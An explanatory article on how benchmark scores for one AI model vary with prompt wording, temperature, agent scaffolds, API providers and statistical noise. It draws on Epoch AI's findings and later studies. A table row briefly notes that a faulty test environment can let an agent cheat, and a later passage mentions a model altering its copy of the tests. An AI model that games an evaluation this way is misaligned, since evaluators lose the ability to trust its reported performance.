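# Why the same AI model gets different benchmark scores: Epoch AI's findings on test settings and API providers

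## What Epoch AI reported and how a benchmark score is made

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. The result is usually a single percentage. In late December 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI published *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post about how much that percentage depends on things other than the model. Two groups can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark because each chooses how to present the tasks and where to run the model. On benchmarks where the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, the choice of software around the model changed scores by up to 15 percentage points (a rise from 74% to 80% is 6 points). The largest differences came with open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, so any company can run them and sell access. One such model scored about half as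 high through some companies' services as through others.

The post appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter of short, opinionated commentary, which gives its writers' views and not necessarily the organisation's. Florian Brand is a likely author, because he presented the tests of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss across many companies as his own work in a 2026 talk, *LLM benchmarks in the time of agents*. Brand is a research engineer at Prime Intellect, and Epoch AI's *Publications* page credits him as co-author of two of its benchmark reviews.

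The experiment behind the post is small. Epoch AI tested five open-weight models and, because of cost, ran the main benchmark four times per service instead of the 8 to 32 times it considers usual. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies through one interface, donated the credits for the runs on its platform. Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control, and the post offers some evidence of this by reporting a fault in how OpenRouter passed on a setting.

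In January 2026, The Decoder covered the post in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The article's summary is mostly accurate, though its headline is much harsher than Epoch AI's. It presents a spread of 74% to 80% for one model as the effect of different configurations, but Epoch AI had found that spread too small to tell apart from chance.

### Who Epoch AI is, and why outsiders rerun benchmarks

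Epoch AI is a non-profit that aims to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading, as its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025). Epoch AI (2026) reported having 21 full-time staff and spending $5 million in 2025. Some of its income comes from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI commissioned its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and xAI and Google DeepMind paid for evaluations of their own models' mathematical ability. Sevilla conceded that Epoch AI at first told FrontierMath's contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Epoch AI now publishes a list of its funders and clients.

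It also runs benchmarks itself and posts the results on a public website. Developers publish scores for their own models too, but they choose which scores to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025, and observed that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where claims about the best model appear. The blog post *State of Benchmarks* gives an example of selective reporting. OpenAI reported a score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified for its model GPT-5.2, then left it out a week later when it announced GPT-5.2-Codex, a version built for coding.

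Published scores also tend to lack the details needed to compare them. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complained that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all released models in the same week, had said very little about the setup, prompts and tools used to produce their scores.

Anthropic claimed that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, since developers often do not disclose their prompt and temperature. The newsletter post reports that by late 2025, developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond matched those of independent runs.

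### One question, from prompt to score

Epoch AI ran most of its tests on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 hard, graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Random guessing scores about 25%.

The evaluator's program first inserts the question and its four options into a prompt template, which is fixed text with instructions for the model. One OpenAI template includes instructions to think step by step and finish with a line that contains "Answer:" and a letter. Epoch AI's regular evaluations work similarly. Their prompts include an instruction to reason before answering but no worked examples, and the system prompt (a separate opening instruction) is empty.

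The program then sends this prompt to the model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. The request can also include several settings. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often part of a word. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely token. The output cap limits how many tokens the model can write in one answer, including its reasoning. Some models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering.

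The request goes to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. It may go directly or through an aggregator such as OpenRouter. A popular open-weight model can have a dozen or more providers, and each provider has its own endpoint for that model.

At the provider, a chat template converts the conversation into the token format the model was trained on. An inference engine, the software that loads the model's weights and runs it, then generates the reply one token at a time. Two widely used engines are vLLM and SGLang. Some providers also quantize the model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. The larger gpt-oss model needs room for replies of more than 32,000 tokens to show its real ability on GPQA-Diamond, but several providers set lower limits.

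The evaluation program has to find the model's chosen letter in the text of its reply. It usually does so with a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text. If the right answer is C, a reply that ends in "Answer: C" gets a point. Under strict rules, a reply that argues correctly for C but never states it in the required form gets nothing, just like a wrong answer. The same is true of an empty reply or one that hits the output cap in mid-argument. On Epoch AI's website, the older model Yi-34B-Chat averages 15% on GPQA-Diamond, well below blind guessing, because it so often got the format wrong. Readers can't tell this from the score alone. They have to check the logs, which Epoch AI publishes for most of the benchmarks it runs.

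The program repeats this for the other 197 questions and calculates the share of correct letters, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. A model whose output is partly random can answer differently each time, so evaluators run the whole set repeatedly and average the results. Epoch AI runs it 16 times for most models. It reports the average with a standard error, which measures how far the score would typically move by chance if someone repeated the measurement.

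### What an agent benchmark adds

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a copy of a real project from the code-hosting site GitHub and an issue that someone reported there. The model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes.

The model cannot do that in one reply, because it needs to look through files, try a change, read the error messages and try again, and a language model on its own can only produce text. A scaffold is software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs it as an agent. (Some sources, including Brand, call it a "harness".) The scaffold sends the model the issue and a description of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program or function, for instance to open a file. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation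 and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or the run reaches a limit.

Scaffolds differ in ways that are easy to overlook. Brand mentions the file-reading tool, which in most scaffolds cuts off long files so that one careless request doesn't give the model tens of thousands of lines. Scaffolds also shorten overlong conversations in different ways. mini-SWE-agent, from the benchmark's creators, gives the model little more than a command line, while commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code provide a set of purpose-built tools.

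The agent's commands run in the test environment, an isolated computer with its own files and resource limits. Each round of the loop is a new API request, so an agent task goes through the whole chain from prompt to provider many times. If a provider occasionally corrupts a tool call, a long repair task can fail, while GPQA-Diamond is unaffected because the model calls no tools there.

### Epoch AI's two groups of causes

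Epoch AI sorts the sources of variation into benchmark setup (how the evaluator runs the test) and model access (how the evaluator reaches the model), with four stages in each. The table gives the headline effect the post reports for each stage. The provider figures are The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart. In tau-bench, one of the benchmarks in the table, the model plays a customer-service agent and a second model plays the customer.

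| Group | Stage | What can differ | Headline effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark setup | Prompt and sampling settings | Instructions, temperature | 74% to 80% for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, not statistically significant |
| Benchmark setup | Scaffold | Tools, instructions, working loop | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified |
| Benchmark setup | Test environment | Files, resources, web access | Usually small, unless the environment is faulty or lets the agent cheat |
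| Benchmark setup | Scoring | Search pattern, tests, grading model | Can be "sizable" where a second model grades or plays a user; no figure |
| Model access | API | Format of the request | Up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI; 23 points on tau-bench, according to MiniMax |
| Model access | Aggregator | Extra layer of software | Occasional new bugs; no figure |
| Model access | Provider | Company that runs the model | About 80% down to below 40% for GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond |
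| Model access | Deployment | Inference engine, chat template, hardware | Small for the way the provider splits the model across chips; no figure for the rest |

The division matters because evaluators control the setup and can describe it in full, but have much less control over access. They can pick a provider but cannot inspect its machines, and they may not notice when an endpoint ignores a setting.

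Epoch AI's diagram of the process marks two stages, the scaffold and the provider, as "high impact". Epoch AI writes that the scaffold has the "single biggest impact on the overall performance", but a few paragraphs later it calls the provider the biggest factor of variance. Both statements can be true if the scaffold has the largest effect on agent benchmarks and the provider has the largest effect for open-weight models, which is probably what the post means. Epoch AI did not vary scaffold and provider together on one benchmark, so the post doesn't establish which matters more.

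The provider and scaffold figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. Epoch AI tested the providers itself and kept everything else constant, although part of the spread for GLM-4.6 comes from failed requests that it counted as wrong answers. Brand explains in his talk that the scaffold figure for Kimi K2 comes from comparing scores reported by different organisations. Their runs may have differed in more than the scaffold. The two figures for the API stage are weaker still, because each comes from a company measuring the advantage of its own interface.

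Both of the main benchmarks are now old. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), which Epoch AI published in May, uses GPQA as the standard example of a "clearly saturated" benchmark, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. It says the same of many classic coding benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis lists GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology, and the coding part of its main index uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 instead of SWE-bench Verified. Age is less of a drawback for studying the measurement itself, because evaluators know roughly what score a given model should reach on these tests, and a result far below it points to a fault in the setup or at the provider.

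The faults have not disappeared since 2025, although Brand says that providers have fixed the bugs he found. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 endpoints in November with copies of the same models that the company runs itself, and 24 of the endpoints scored lower by more than chance would explain. They served six open-weight models, including the larger gpt-oss model that Epoch AI had tested.

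## Prompt wording, temperature and chance variation

An evaluator has to choose the words around each question and the settings to send with it. GPQA-Diamond came with code for running it, but evaluators now usually rewrite the test to fit software that runs many models on many benchmarks. Epoch AI compared four of these rewrites, one from the research group EleutherAI, one from the AI chip company Groq, and two from OpenAI. OpenAI's two are in its general library, *simple-evals*, and in the code it released with gpt-oss. All four use the same questions and answer options.

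| Implementation | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and adds "Let's think step by step" | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Think step by step, then end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
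| Groq, openbench | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Some of these choices are copied from older ones. In a proposed change to openbench, the developer Xceron (2025) traced openbench's system message to simple-evals and noted that OpenAI's newer gpt-oss code no longer has one.

Knowing which library someone used is not enough to tell which test they ran, because EleutherAI's library contains several versions of GPQA. *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* describes an attempt to run the multiple-choice version on an OpenAI model that ended in an error message. That version compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of asking it to write an answer, and OpenAI's chat API does not supply the probabilities it needs.

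Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It judged the differences not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them, because the test had only 198 questions and scores varied about as much when it reran a single implementation.

The Decoder attributed the range to the settings without mentioning either reason, and claimed in its key points that scores shift "a lot" with prompt wording and temperature. Epoch AI's test does not support that claim for this model on this benchmark. It takes some arithmetic to tell whether the test supports the opposite claim, that the settings make no difference.

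### How far chance moves a score

Give each question 1 point if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the model's true rate of correct answers. A correct answer lies 1 − *p* above that rate and happens with probability *p*. A wrong answer lies *p* below it and happens with probability 1 − *p*. The average squared distance, or variance, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

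standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a score of 77%, the middle of Epoch AI's range, on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03, or 3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, to each side, from 71% to 83%. Epoch AI's range falls well inside this interval. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions.

This standard error combines two kinds of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. A different draw of 198 might have been easier or harder. The model's own answers also vary from run to run. If the evaluator runs every question *K* times and averages, the variance of the score becomes:

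variance = ( question variance + run variance / *K* ) / *n*

More runs therefore reduce only the run variance. Only more questions can reduce the rest.

How much this helps depends on the sizes of the two parts. Wang (2025) measured them for many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, and found that a simple mathematical model of question difficulty fits the data well. That mathematical model implies that each part makes up half the variance of a single run. The table below applies this split to a score of 77% on 198 questions. Its third and fourth columns are for two settings of the same AI model, and assume that the same questions are hard under both, so the question variance cancels out.

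| Runs per setting | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the difference between two settings | Difference an evaluator would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 4 | 2.4 points | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 16 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |

Going beyond four runs adds little to an estimate of how good a model is at graduate-level science. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single run at 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Epoch AI still reported a standard error of 3 points after 16 runs. Extra runs help much more when testing whether a prompt changes the score on these particular questions, because the questions are the same each time.

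Epoch AI's second reason, the variation between reruns, is therefore better than its first, the small number of questions, which matters less when every setting faces the same ones. Under the table's assumptions, run variance alone would put 95% of single runs between about 73% and 81%, which agrees with what Epoch AI saw. A spread of 6 points across several settings is unremarkable if each figure came from one run, but chance would rarely produce it if each was an average of four or more. The post does not include the number of runs for this test, so the result is best read as inconclusive. It rules out a very large effect of the prompt, but an effect of a few points is still possible.

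Published standard errors are often wrong, and usually too small. If a model answers 198 questions 16 times each and scores 77%, treating the 3,168 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 2.2. Related questions cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller got a standard error three times as large after allowing for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

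Another mistake is to report only how much the score varies between runs, which ignores the question variance. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a widely used agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks at the time, for doing this. Reporting only the variation between runs is correct only when nobody needs to know how the test-taker would do on other questions. Wang's example is a driving test whose full list of questions is public.

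### Comparing two settings question by question

Two total scores are not enough to tell whether a difference is real. In an invented example, a model gets 159 of the 198 questions right (80%) in one run with prompt A and 147 (74%) in one run with prompt B. From these totals alone, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 3.1²), or about 4.2 points, so the 6-point gap could well be chance.

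The evaluator can compare the prompts better with the individual answers. Only the questions that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with the other help show which prompt is better. If the prompts are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one.

Suppose the two runs disagree on 30 questions, with A right on 21 and B right on 9. Thirty coin tosses split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so the difference is probably real. If the runs instead disagree on 60 questions, with A right on 36 and B right on 24, the gap is still 12 questions. But 60 tosses split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance.

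Four prompts make six pairs, so an evaluator who tests every pair and reports only the largest gap will find a "significant" difference more than 4% of the time.

Statisticians call this a paired comparison. It works for different models as well as different prompts, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang shows the benefit on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. In an ordinary comparison of single runs, two models that each solve about half the problems have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

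Paired comparisons are an old and easy calculation, but they require the result for every question, and developers mostly publish only total scores. When those results are available, *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can calculate paired comparisons from the output of EleutherAI's harness.

### Temperature

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces run variance, but Miller advises against it because it can increase the variance between questions. At temperature 0, a model always picks the likelier answer. If it used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, it now always gets it right, and if it used to get it right 40% of the time, it now always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, where these rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the run variance disappears but the question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 either way, but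 at temperature 0 the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated runs.

In practice, even temperature 0 does not make runs identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight coding models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures (0 and the one recommended by the model's developers). It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs at temperature 0 varied about as much as the others, because small rounding differences in the provider's hardware and software can still change which token is most likely.

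One changed token can determine whether a model solves a task. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

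Differences between runs can grow larger on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, reports that the same model scored 0.679 out of 1 in one run of a task and 0 in another, although the software started in the same state each time.

Temperature also changed the average score, but only for some models. Over ten runs at each setting, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With the other scaffold, its score was about 15 points lower at temperature 0. For Devstral-2 with the first scaffold, the two settings gave 63.5% and 63.8%. An evaluator who set every model to temperature 0 to be fair would have badly underrated DeepSWE-preview and barely changed Devstral-2's score.

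Newer commercial models seem less sensitive, at least on short questions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026; the first author is a different Wang) mainly compares APIs with chatbots, but it also tested the effect of API settings alone. The study ran GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and with two values of top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. The benchmarks were BBQ, which tests for social bias, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The largest difference between any two settings was 1.6 points, and none of the differences was significant.

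This is decent but not strong evidence that temperature matters little for such questions. Each setting got only three runs, and the HellaSwag sample had 93 questions, so one question changes a score by more than a percentage point. The models also ran with reasoning mode off, so the result may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

### Where the prompt still matters

The belief that wording can greatly affect a score comes from an earlier generation of models. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, in a slide credited to Brand, describes early evaluation as giving the model a prompt, getting an answer and grading it, with nearly all the possible mistakes in the prompt's formatting. Many of the models were base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to follow instructions. Evaluators showed them worked examples or told them they were an expert programmer. OpenAI calls these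 habits carryovers from that time and says simple-evals uses plain instructions because they are closer to how people use the models.

Bjarnason and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which prompt changes that don't affect meaning, such as changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of the examples, shifted scores substantially. Some early chat models, such as Yi-34B-Chat in Epoch AI's runs, also could not reliably follow the answer format.

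Current reasoning models work through a question whether or not the prompt asks them to, and they rarely get the format wrong. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt typically has little effect on their scores on simple benchmarks. For models without a reasoning mode, asking them to think step by step can still matter, and two of the four implementations don't ask. Prompts also matter more in agent benchmarks, where they are part of the scaffold.

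A long system message can still change the scores of recent models a lot. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden system messages to API requests for five models. On ARC, a multiple-choice science exam and the closest of their benchmarks to GPQA, no model's score changed by more than about 2 points. But on HellaSwag, GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88.3% to 63.0%. On a test of whether a model tells people in a quarrel what they want to hear, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 85.8% to 55.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79.2% to 88.0%. A record that contains only "system message: yes" does not distinguish "You are a helpful assistant" from several pages of product instructions.

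Reasoning effort has a larger and more regular effect than either wording or temperature. On GPQA, OpenAI lists o3-mini at 67.6% with low effort, 74.9% with medium and 77.2% with high. For the larger gpt-oss model, Accenture's *gpt-oss-120b* page gives 67.1%, 73.1% and 80.1%, and the last figure matches OpenAI's chart. The 13-point gap between low and high effort for this model is more than twice the spread Epoch AI found across prompts and temperatures.

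The effect is smaller when a model already scores close to the maximum. In tests by Wang and colleagues, changing the amount of reasoning moved scores by 1.4 points on average. Only one of eight comparisons was significant, a rise from 92.1% to 94.4% for GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag. Switching reasoning off had a larger effect, lowering that model's score to between 85.5% and 87.1%.

### Choosing and recording the settings

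On question-and-answer benchmarks, a short prompt that specifies the exact answer format is enough. The system message should stay empty unless the developer recommends one or the evaluator wants to test a particular product. If a score looks odd, it helps to read some of the answers before trying other wordings, because format problems are easy to see there. Trying many prompts and publishing the best result inflates the score, because the best result is partly due to luck.

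Each model should run at the temperature its developer recommends. Artificial Analysis does this, and uses 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others when there is no recommendation. Epoch AI leaves each model at its API's default. Under both policies, different models run at different temperatures, which is fairer than it sounds, as DeepSWE-preview's result shows. Every reported score should include the reasoning effort next to the model's name, because gpt-oss-120b can score 67% or 80% depending on that setting.

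The number of runs required depends on the size of the difference the evaluator needs to detect. Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made benchmarks, runs *GPQA* four times by default. By the estimates in the table above, that is enough to detect a difference of about 4 points between two settings of one model. The difference between two models must be larger to be detected, because the same questions are not equally hard for both. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions give 1/12, which changes the figures to about 12.9 and 6.8.) Even with unlimited runs, the smallest detectable difference would not fall much below 6 points.

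Agent benchmarks need repeated runs just as much, but each run is expensive. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a real improvement of 5 points takes two runs of each agent. Detecting 2 points takes nine runs and 1 point takes 36, so a single run of each model is not enough to establish a 2-point gain. These numbers account only for variation between runs, so they apply to the 500 tasks in the benchmark and not to software repair in general.

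Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page is a good example of how to document an evaluation. It says the company used all 198 questions with five attempts each, for 990 answers per model, at temperature 0.6 and without a fixed random seed. It also explains how the software shuffles the four options so that they appear in the same order every time. A complete record would add the full text of the prompt and system message, the reasoning effort, the output cap, the standard error, and whether that error includes question variance. The evaluator should also keep the result of every question in every run, because a later paired comparison requires these results.

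## Choosing the scaffold for agent benchmarks

For an agent benchmark, the evaluator also has to choose or build the scaffold, the software that runs the model. This choice usually changes the score more than prompt wording or temperature. The largest gaps Epoch AI found between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified were 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Following one task through a scaffold shows how such gaps can arise.

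### One repair task, step by step

Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives the example of an issue in sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could fix it in under 15 minutes, and the human fix changed five lines.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a scaffold that gives the model a starting prompt containing the issue, the repository, the available tools and its token limit. The prompt also includes an instruction not to change the tests, because the project's own tests determine the grade. Without that instruction, a model might rename a method, update its copy of the tests to match, and fail the project's tests even though its code works.

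The model then has to find the five lines. Epoch AI's scaffold lets it run commands in bash, a Linux command line, and read the output. In 2025 Epoch AI used tools from a different scaffold, SWE-Agent, which has its own search tool, a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, and an editor with a linter, which flags errors in code. Brand and Denain wrote at the time that these tools worked better than plain shell commands. A small viewer saves tokens, but a model that needs to understand a 400-line class has to read it in four pieces.

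The tool format matters most for file editing. Developers train their models with particular tools, and a model may write invalid calls when given an unfamiliar one. In Epoch AI's 2025 runs, some models often failed to call SWE-Agent's tools correctly, so they failed the task whether or not they could have fixed the bug. The current scaffold provides two editing tools, one in the style of Anthropic's text editor and one in the style of OpenAI's apply_patch. Epoch AI chose them because they belong to the two leading APIs for coding models and other developers often adopt them.

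After the edit, the model runs the code and tries again if necessary. Every round resends the whole conversation, so long attempts get expensive quickly. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, *n* rounds resend 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of earlier conversation, or about 2.5 million for 50 rounds and 9.9 million for 100.

Providers can cache this repeated text by storing the processed version and reusing it. Epoch AI allows 20 million cached tokens and 2 million other tokens per task. In the example, the model would reach the cached-token limit after about 140 rounds and then have to submit whatever it had. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only when something went wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop. A much tighter limit would also cut off slow attempts that were going well.

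Some scaffolds make several attempts and submit the one that looks best. If a model solves a task half the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A scaffold that submitted a working attempt whenever there was one would reach that rate, while one that picked at random would stay at 50%. Brand and Denain recommend looking at the score for a single attempt, which is cheaper to produce and closer to what users of products like Claude Code experience.

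### How far the score moves

The table shows scores for the same model with two scaffolds. The first three rows come from Brand and Denain and use SWE-bench Verified. The other three come from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, and use SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

| Model | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
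| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's 2025 setup) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) | 24.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) | 7.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex CLI) | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% (Terminus-2) | 50.7% (Codex CLI) | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex CLI) | 14.7 points |

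The DeepSeek gap is the largest but also the hardest to interpret, because two organisations ran the tests. Agentless takes the model through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it choose its next action. That probably helps a model that is good at programming but bad at calling tools.

Brand and Denain's figures don't support their conclusion that the scaffold determines performance on this benchmark as much as the model does. GPT-4o's better score is still 29 points below Claude 3.7's worse one, and neither model gained more than about 10 points from switching scaffolds.

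*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* offers a cleaner comparison because CAIS ran both scaffolds, Terminus-2 and Codex CLI, itself. Terminus-2 gives the model a command line and no special tools. Codex CLI is OpenAI's own coding agent, and CAIS used it to check whether it could reproduce OpenAI's published scores of 57.7% for GPT-5.4, 54.4% for mini and 52.4% for nano.

This check helps separate the scaffold's effect from other causes of the score gap. OpenAI's published score for nano is 15 points above CAIS's Terminus-2 score, and switching to Codex CLI accounts for nearly all of that gap. For the full GPT-5.4, the gap is about 7 points, and the scaffold accounts for 4 of them. The remaining 3 must come from other differences in setup or from chance.

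Epoch AI says scaffolds matter especially for weaker models, and the GPT-5.4 family fits that pattern. CAIS also mentions a 25-point gap for the older GPT-5, more than twice the largest gap Epoch AI gives for that model on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks and scaffolds differ, so neither gap is a general estimate of how much GPT-5 depends on its scaffold.

A developer's own setup does not always produce the higher score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the plain Terminus-2 scaffold, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported with its own setup. A single run on 731 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so this difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the plain scaffold lowered the model's score.

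### Epoch AI's version 2.0.0

Epoch AI replaced its setup for SWE-bench Verified on 12 February 2026. Version 2.0.0 changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits. Epoch AI reran key models and found that their performance improved "significantly", but the changelog does not list before-and-after scores for individual models.

Even with those scores, nobody could credit the improvement to the scaffold alone, because all three parts changed at once. A model might have gained from better editing tools, a repaired environment or a larger token limit. To separate these effects, Epoch AI would have had to test the changes in different combinations. Three changes make eight possible combinations, and each would have to be run on hundreds of tasks.

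The upgrade also meant that old and new scores were no longer directly comparable. If a model scored 60% before February and its successor scored 70% afterwards, the difference could come from the model, the setup or both. Epoch AI's default graph therefore shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, which leaves out older models unless Epoch AI reran them.

Epoch AI made three smaller updates by early March and did not expect any of them to change existing scores. One added Claude Code and Codex as alternative scaffolds. It also added newer versions of OpenAI's editing and command-line tools for models released after GPT-5.1, so the standard scaffold is no longer identical for every model.

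### One model, 70% and 100%

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a striking current example. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games in which an agent must explore and work out the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with human players.

The *Results* page of ARC Prize, the non-profit that created the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with a "provider adapter", a setup that uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

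The two setups, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, differ in what information they carry from one request to the next. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and lets a model write notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

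In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the importance of these two features. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. With reasoning kept and compaction on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

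ARC Prize initially defended its approach. The Decoder reports its reply that official scores use one standard method without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. In September it began to report both results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has a full set of scores and costs for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
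|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Each score comes from a single run, but chance cannot explain gaps of 36 to 80 points. The adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort. Reasoning effort makes a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter, so an evaluator's conclusions about it would depend on the harness. Oddly, the model did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because it put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

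These results also qualify Epoch AI's rule that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. GPT-6 Astra was one of the strongest models available, yet its score fell by more than a third when the harness discarded its reasoning.

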